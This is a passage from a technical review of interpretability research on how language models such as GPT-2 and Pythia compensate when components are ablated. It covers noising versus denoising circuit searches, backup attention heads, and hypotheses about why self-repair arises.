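In the last row, denoising copies $A_2$'s activation from the clean run. That activation is 1 under overdetermination but 0 under preemption, where $A_1$ suppresses the backup $A_2$. Copying a 0 into the corrupted run restores nothing, so denoising can't find a silent backup, though it does find the primary component, which noising misses. An experimenter could instead copy $A_2$'s activation from a clean run in which $A_1$ is ablated. That activation is 1, but getting it still requires ablating the primary component first.

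The real backups in GPT-2 Small already somewhat support the correct name in the intact run, so denoising would probably understate their importance but not hide it completely.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that denoising a late component can restore the answer without identifying the earlier components it depends on, because its clean activation already contains the results of their computation. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" without identifying the head, whereas noising identifies both.

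### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use this asymmetry to search for circuits. They describe every circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which they define as gates where the components' separate contributions add up. Noising finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates.

Running both a noising and a denoising search reveals the type of each connection. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. Running both searches takes roughly twice as much work as an ordinary search, but far less work than testing combinations.

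The classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If the noising search keeps more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising search and look like AND connections. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues give both circuits the same number of connections. This worked acceptably in their tests, but it is an assumption about the model.

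Chen and colleagues tried the combined method with three existing search algorithms on GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task and two others. At equal sizes, removing the combined circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, so the combined circuit had left out less. Results also varied less between runs. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, using the most variable algorithm, two circuits found by noising alone differed by about 90 more connections on average than two found by the combined method. However, the combined circuits reproduced the intact model's output no better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

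The gates also fit what researchers knew about the task. OR gates nearly always joined components with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined components with different functions, as when an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head.

Preemption doesn't fit any of the three gates, because each gate describes how components affect a third component, not each other. Chen and colleagues' searches cut individual connections. Cutting only A's connection to the output in the four-run example causes the full loss of 2.1, because B still receives A's signal and stays inactive. Denoising the same connection also has an effect, so A would be classified as an ADDER input. B's connection to the output carries nothing in either the clean or the corrupted run, so both searches miss it.

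Their results for the name movers are consistent with this. Although removing all three heads does little damage, the circuit map shows them feeding the output through an ADDER gate. Cutting connections is a good way to avoid underrating the primary component, but it would still miss a fully dormant backup.

### Mueller's other remedies

Mueller's main proposal generalises denoising. He recommends ablating active components and injecting high activations into inactive ones, then keeping a component if either intervention affects the behaviour. Injection solves the problem in the last row of the preemption table, because setting $A_2$ to 1 in the corrupted run produces the output whatever value $A_2$ had in the clean run.

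Injection has to take place where the behaviour is absent, since adding a second cause to the intact model may change nothing. It also requires a definition of "high", which is simple for a neuron with one activation but harder for an attention head that writes a vector of hundreds of numbers. Finally, it shows what a component could do if activated, but not that the component takes over when the primary one fails. A neuron that promotes "Mary" would pass the test even if it never became active on these prompts under any ablation. To rule this out, an experimenter can check whether the component reaches a similar activation after the primary set is ablated.

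He also suggests greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing all combinations. At each stage, the experimenter ablates the component whose removal now does the most damage, then measures the rest again. This works in the four-run example because A's loss of 0.3 puts it first, and B's loss then becomes visible. Collecting eleven of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads this way would take 1,529 evaluations.

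Greedy search ranks components by how much damage their removal does, and compensation distorts that measure. If B compensated fully for the loss of A, removing A would do no more damage than removing an irrelevant component, and the search would have no reason to start with A. The indirect object task has a milder form of this problem. Gong and colleagues found that removing the S-inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31 logits and removing the induction heads a drop of 1.34, compared with 0.28 for the name movers. A greedy search would probably start with heads from the first two groups, but removing those is a much poorer way to reveal the backup name movers than removing the name movers. Choosing the first set to remove by the gap between direct and total effects avoids this problem.

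More varied prompts should help mainly with overdetermination. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third that predicts country names using either. On a narrow set of questions, the first two might always be active together, so neither would seem necessary. Questions that involve only geography or only politics would activate one without the other. Varied prompts could also expose a backup that does the same job on other text, as Rushing and Nanda report for the backup name movers. They would not expose a backup that becomes active only when something inside the model fails, because no prompt alone would cause that failure.

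Finally, Mueller proposes testing search methods on small models with redundancy built in, where the right answer is known. Chen and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. If $x$ is the sum of the active heads' outputs, $\max(0, x - 1)$ behaves as an AND gate and $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ as an OR gate. On the OR gate with noising, two of the three algorithms found one head and the third found neither, but all three found both heads with denoising.

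Gong and colleagues tested their score, growth, on simulated data containing 100 planted backups and 100 inert components. Each backup's effect was about 0.04 before the primary components were removed and 0.42 afterwards. Growth separated backups from inert components with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.42 for single ablation, but its ROC-AUC fell to 0.63 when the noise was increased. The simulation confirms that growth detects the pattern it was designed to detect, but it doesn't include a network in which one component suppresses another. A better test would be to train a small transformer in which an earlier head suppresses a later one, then check whether a search that starts without the primary set can find both.

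## How common compensation is and what might explain it

How often language models compensate for an ablation depends on what counts as compensation. Under the broadest definition, any downstream response that reduces the damage counts, and researchers have found such responses in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and several other model families. A narrower definition requires a later component to increase its own support for the answer. The evidence for this covers fewer models, and the size of the effect varies a great deal between them. The strictest definition also requires that component to be silent in the intact run. The best candidates are still the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, and they aren't fully silent. Most published figures use the broadest definition, so they don't measure how often preemption occurs.

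### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda conducted the broadest survey of self-repair. They ablated attention heads one at a time in models ranging from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama-7B, using text from The Pile, the large mixed dataset used to train the Pythia models. They used 1 million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others.

After each resample ablation, they recorded the change in the logit of the token that came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first. In Pythia-1B, averaged over all tokens, many heads had a total effect smaller than their direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer. In this model, only the final normalisation follows those heads, so some of the repair involves no other component.

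Most heads strongly support the correct token on only a small fraction of text, so Rushing and Nanda studied each head on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, or 20,000 out of a million. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every model they plotted, though the amount varied within a layer. This selection makes repair easier to see, but it also favours tokens on which other components support the same answer, which leaves normalisation more of that support to magnify. The amount of repair may be different on the other 98 percent of tokens.

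The concentration in later layers may also be partly due to the method. Early heads have small direct effects, so by this definition there is little to compensate for. Ahmad and colleagues add that reading a component's contribution from the logits becomes less reliable further from the output, which they say is why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer.

Repair was usually partial and very uneven. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. Two of them, L20H6 and L22H11, were repaired on average, but by amounts that varied widely from token to token. The other two, L20H14 and L23H1, showed no clear relation between direct effect and loss. L20H14 often has a large direct effect, so the model may be restoring nearly all of it. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the direct effect.

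They had suspected that ablating whole layers was too drastic and that ablating single heads would give more regular results, but it didn't. A rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70 percent", which would extend McGrath and colleagues' figure to single heads, does not fit these data.

The survey also excluded cases of what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, in which ablating a helpful head made later components perform worse. It therefore shows that self-repair is widespread among late heads, but not how often repair outweighs breakage across a whole model.

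### Larger models restored less

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares models at equal damage, which the survey doesn't do. It tests the indirect object task on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each model, the researchers identified the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit, then set more and more of them to zero. Because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they compared the models at the point where the lost direct contribution, the deficit, was 0.5 logits.

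Gupta and colleagues split the response into the release of copy-suppression heads, the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and the effect of the final normalisation. The table combines the last two for the smallest and largest models. Some entries were calculated by subtracting their rounded figures.

| Lead of the right name, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact run | 1.1 | 0.2 |
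| Deficit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by release of suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored by everything else | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model restored slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored about a quarter of its loss. Release of suppression accounts for roughly three quarters of this difference. The largest model suppresses the right name much less in the intact run, so an ablation has less suppression to release. The 0.5-logit deficit is 11 to 13 percent of the intact lead in both models, so its relative size doesn't explain the difference.

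Other attention heads also took over less in larger models. In a second experiment, where the deficit was about 0.8 logits, these heads offset about 80 percent of what remained after release in the 410-million-parameter model, but only 9 percent in the largest. Most of the drop came between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Selected backup responses still protected the answer in every model. Gupta and colleagues count any head outside the ablated and copy-suppression groups toward takeover, including name-copying heads that were already active, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the responding heads were silent before the ablation.

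They found the same downward trend in another family, OPT, but this does not establish that large models in general compensate little. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored most of the loss in its middle layers, though on factual recall and after the ablation of whole layers. Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and normalisation 0.14. The balance between release and takeover therefore differs between model families as well as between sizes.

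One of their tests also shows that a model can compensate for components that are degraded rather than deleted. They reduced the precision of the weights in ten heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The right name's lead fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up about 68 percent of the loss.

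### A search that found no backup

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup circuit and didn't find one. They studied how models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for something like a storm. They measured this as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

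They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, using only sentence pairs on which the model made both choices correctly. In each model, they ranked the connections between components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between the two sentences when copied from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run. The circuit contained 1.74 percent of the connections in Qwen and between 7 and 13 percent in the other models.

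Punzo and colleagues then removed the circuit and repeated the search among the remaining connections. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05 percent of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit restored 1.6 to 5.6 percent.

An ablation in the full model gave a similar result. Replacing the signals on those 20 connections with signals from the other sentence left less than 6 percent of the difference, while doing the same to other groups of 20 left at least 58 percent. The rest of the network therefore compensates little, if at all, for the loss of the top 20.

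The search could still have missed several kinds of backup. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might be spread over many connections, or might appear only with different sentences or a different measure. The circuit contained early connections that carry information about the verb, including a high-ranking one from the input to the first MLP block. Removing these connections may have deprived a backup of information it needed, just as removing the heads that detect the repeated "John" would deprive a backup name mover of its signal. A fairer test would remove only the late MLP blocks that contribute most directly to the choice of noun.

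Any backup that was already partly active, like those in GPT-2 Small, might have been part of the original circuit, in which case Punzo and colleagues would have removed it with the rest. A fully silent backup poses the problem described earlier for denoising, because its output in the intact run contains nothing to restore.

The replacement signals also come from a sentence that calls for the opposite kind of noun (a dose of −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale), so a backup would have to overcome a wrong signal as well as supply the right one. The study is good evidence that these models have no substitute for the early part of the animacy circuit, but much weaker evidence about whether later components can replace one another.

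### Deleting whole layers

Experiments that delete whole layers can make compensation look more common than it is. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) replaced each layer's output with zeros, and also swapped neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that, on 1 million tokens from The Pile, the altered models ranked the same token first as the originals 72 to 95 percent of the time.

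The first layer was an exception, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar result from an earlier deletion experiment, in which only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other barely increased perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error.

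These experiments measure only the total effect. Suppose the correct token leads by 3.0 logits and a layer contributes 0.2 of that. Deleting the layer leaves the same token in first place even if no other component responds. An experimenter would also need to measure the layer's direct effect to show compensation.

Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust to losing one. Part of the reason may be that each layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. A single layer makes up 8 percent of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but only 2 percent of GPT-2 XL, which has 48. This robustness is compatible with self-repair but isn't a measure of it.

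### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in what they removed and what they measured, so the results below can't be averaged into one rate.

| Study | Unit ablated | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Three name movers together | GPT-2 Small | Gap between two names | Lost 0.28 logits, though the heads contributed 2.52 |
| McGrath and colleagues | One layer at a time | One 7-billion-parameter model | Logit of the top-ranked token | About 70% restored in the middle layers |
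| Rushing and Nanda | One head at a time | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, up to 7 billion parameters | Logit of the correct token, mainly on selected text | Repair of many late heads, usually partial and highly variable |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two neurons, weakened or reversed in steps | Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | Change in later components' support for a verdict | 68 of 81 selected directions responded, mostly as counterweights |
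| Gupta and colleagues | Groups of name-copying heads | Six Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters | Lead of the right name at an equal deficit | About 110% restored in the smallest, 24% in the largest |
| Punzo and colleagues | 20 connections, or a whole circuit | Four models, up to 4 billion parameters | Preference for animate or inanimate nouns | No compact backup found |
| Lad and colleagues | One whole layer at a time | Eight GPT-2 and Pythia models | Share of top-ranked tokens unchanged | 72 to 95% kept, except for the first layer |

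None of these studies measured what proportion of heads have a backup, or how often a backup would take over in ordinary predictions. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text, but they didn't sort the responding components into backups and counterweights. The tests of conditional co-ablation in eight other models don't provide these figures either, because they didn't establish whether the heads they found had been dormant.

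The rate in today's largest models is also unknown. The largest model in the table has 12 billion parameters, and the trend in Pythia comes from one task. Compensation among early layers is even harder to estimate, because most of the methods above measure changes in direct support for an answer.

### Why would a trained network compensate?

McGrath and colleagues point out that it is puzzling for training to produce the Hydra effect. A model in normal use never has a layer ablated, so the ability to withstand ablation looks like a waste of parameters. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the reason for this ability as an open question. Any explanation has to cover both why some components oppose the model's answer and why others could supply it, since a reason for one isn't necessarily a reason for the other.

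#### Dropout

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, because a model trained with dropout should make fewer errors during training if it still works without any one part. If so, models trained without dropout should show little or no backup behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without any form of dropout, and they conclude that this disproves the dropout explanation. They have shown that dropout isn't necessary for the effect, but dropout could still strengthen backups in models trained with it.

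Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout helps explain why GPT-2 withstood layer deletion better than Pythia. But GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less, and the two families arrange attention and MLP blocks differently. Lad and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M both have 24 layers and are close in size, so comparing them would help control for layer size.

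Dropout may have the opposite effect on counterweights, making them less likely to form. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, and they tentatively connect its absence in the other two, GPT-2 and Phi, to dropout. They note that Phi-3's design places dropout after its attention and MLP blocks. The connection seems plausible, since a layer can't reliably cancel its predecessor's output if training keeps deleting random parts of it. But the design doesn't show how often training used dropout. Dropout might encourage takeover while discouraging cancellation, in which case a single measure of self-repair would hide both effects. The direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, and measure takeover and release separately.

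#### Accidental failures during training

McGrath and colleagues suggest that something like dropout may happen by accident. Training changes all of a network's weights at once, and some changes may temporarily break a component. A network that could keep working despite such failures would have an advantage during training, even if the ability was useless afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

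The idea predicts that components sometimes fail during training, and that compensation grows most for the ones that fail most often. Researchers could check this with saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Gupta et al. and Patrawala et al. examined such copies, but they tracked suppression and opposition between layers, not failures.

The conjecture helps explain fully silent backups. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the model's error. A component that never contributed on any training text would receive no useful adjustment, so it would be unlikely to become a good backup unless the primary component sometimes failed. But a backup that does the same job on other text can learn from that text. The backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, so accidental failures aren't needed to explain them. The conjecture also doesn't explain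 why a network would learn counterweights, which oppose the answer while everything is working.

#### Many paths through the residual stream

Lad and colleagues attribute robustness partly to residual connections, which let each layer's output reach the end of the network without passing through every later layer. They suggest that training then produces many fairly shallow subnetworks that jointly determine the answer, with none depending too heavily on another.

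Image networks provide some support. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* cites earlier findings that networks with residual connections could lose layers without much harm, even when no layers had been dropped during training, while networks without them could not. In language models, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, as one would expect if the model's prediction combined contributions from several neurons.

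Voting, in which each component adds its own contribution to the logits, explains why removing a layer needn't break the layers after it, but it doesn't explain self-repair. If a component adds 1.0 to a logit and all other contributions stay the same, removing it lowers the logit by exactly 1.0, so its total effect equals its direct effect. Self-repair requires other components' contributions to change when the first is removed.

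#### Iterative inference

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer refines it. Rushing and Nanda apply this to tasks such as moving a name. In their account, an early component signals that the task needs doing, and the first capable head does it and signals that it is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the early component's signal remains, so a later head with the same ability does the task.

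A simple formula shows how this could produce both takeover and release. Let $g$ be the support for an answer when a later layer reads the stream, and $t$ the level of support that the available evidence warrants. Suppose the layer closes a fraction $\rho$ of the gap by adding

$$\rho\,(t - g).$$

The layer opposes the answer when the support is too high and adds support when it is too low. In either case, if ablating an earlier component lowers $g$ by $d$, the layer's contribution rises by $\rho d$. After $k$ such layers, the remaining drop is $d(1-\rho)^k$. With $\rho = 0.2$, one layer leaves 80 percent of the drop and five leave 33 percent.

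In this version, a component's contribution falls linearly as the earlier signal grows stronger, which resembles what Ahmad and colleagues measured. But a component with a fixed connection that subtracts part of another's output would produce the same line, so we can't conclude from the measurement that the layer is improving a guess.

Rushing and Nanda ran a more specific test, in which they added a head's output to its own input so that the head received its answer before producing it. One head in GPT-2 Medium, L21H1, then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew in proportion when they added three or five times the output. One would expect this from a head that stops once its task is done. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because increasing support for an answer that is already present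 doesn't obviously reduce an error.

Lad and colleagues' layer swaps also give some support to iterative inference. If each layer makes a small improvement to whatever it receives, the order shouldn't matter much, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The first layer is different because it prepares information that all later layers need. Rushing and Nanda note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired either, and that the S-inhibition heads belong to a circuit whose steps must happen in a particular order. The animacy result fits the same exception. Iterative inference is therefore a more convincing explanation for late components that adjust an answer than for early ones that supply the information it depends on.

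The Pythia results don't fit the simplest version of the formula. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and Pythia-410M has 24, so the larger model would seem to have more chances to correct a loss, yet its attention heads offset much less of it. Either each of the larger model's layers corrects less, or its name-copying heads come so late that few layers remain after them to compensate.

#### Correcting an overshoot

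Gupta and colleagues' hypothesis explains only the release of counterweights. They measured each model's preference between the two names after each layer of the intact run. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, the lead was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models build up too much support for the correct name, which later heads then reduce. Self-repair would then be a side effect, because removing the source of the excess also removes the need for the correction.

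The hypothesis predicts that models with a larger overshoot have stronger suppression and release more of it after an ablation. The comparison across sizes broadly agrees. Gupta and colleagues also examined four of the models at several stages of training and found that suppression roughly followed the size of the overshoot. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that one causes the other. A stronger test would be to change the overshoot during training and check whether suppression changes with it.

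Lad and colleagues found something similar on ordinary text. In every model they checked, the neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens were most common in the final layers, and some Pythia models became less certain of their predictions near the output. Counterweights could therefore often come from correcting overconfident predictions, but such correction doesn't explain why a head that contributed almost nothing would start to supply the answer.

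#### Superposition

McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as an alternative explanation that others have suggested. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. McGrath and colleagues don't explain how this would cause the Hydra effect, and they report no test.

One possibility is that later components learn to remove the interference between overlapping features. Ablating a component would remove its output and the interference it causes, so the later components would have less to subtract. This predicts more release where the features overlap more. Smaller models have fewer dimensions, so Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this prediction, but they fit the overshoot hypothesis equally well. Researchers would have to measure the overlap itself to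 tell the two hypotheses apart.

#### Recovering from corrupted input

Self-repair might instead be one case of a more general ability to cope with damaged information. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied whether models can answer correctly when part of the prompt is missing or wrong. They trained two small transformers without MLP blocks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. All the training sequences were correct, but in new sequences they corrupted between 10 and 90 percent of the numbers. The ten-layer model still answered correctly half the time when 40 percent of the numbers were corrupted.

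This shows that a model can learn to tolerate damaged input without being trained on it, which removes one reason to think that self-repair must come from dropout or accidental failures. The analogy is limited, though, because an ablation damages the computation and leaves the whole prompt intact. When numbers are missing from a regular sequence, the remaining ones usually contain enough information to continue it, since the rule repeats many times. Garg and Beck call the two problems related but distinct.

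They also traced where the useful information was by replacing activations from the corrupted run with activations from a clean one at each layer. In the first layer, replacing them at the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as replacing them at the other positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from the final position. Five larger models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks. Later attention layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiment may similarly have retrieved the missing information from earlier positions.

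Garg and Beck did combine corrupted input with ablation in the small models. Removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer left average accuracy across the tested layers close to normal. But that average could hide an essential layer, since if one layer in ten were essential, losing it would lower the average by only a tenth. They also didn't compare the drop in accuracy with the heads' direct effects, so the result could mean either that other components compensated or that most layers contributed little.

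If both abilities have a common cause, training a model to handle corrupted input should also increase self-repair after an ablation. Garg and Beck have already trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, which raised the corruption level at which its accuracy fell to half from 40 to 90 percent. Measuring the direct and total effects of its heads before and after this training would test whether self-repair increased too.
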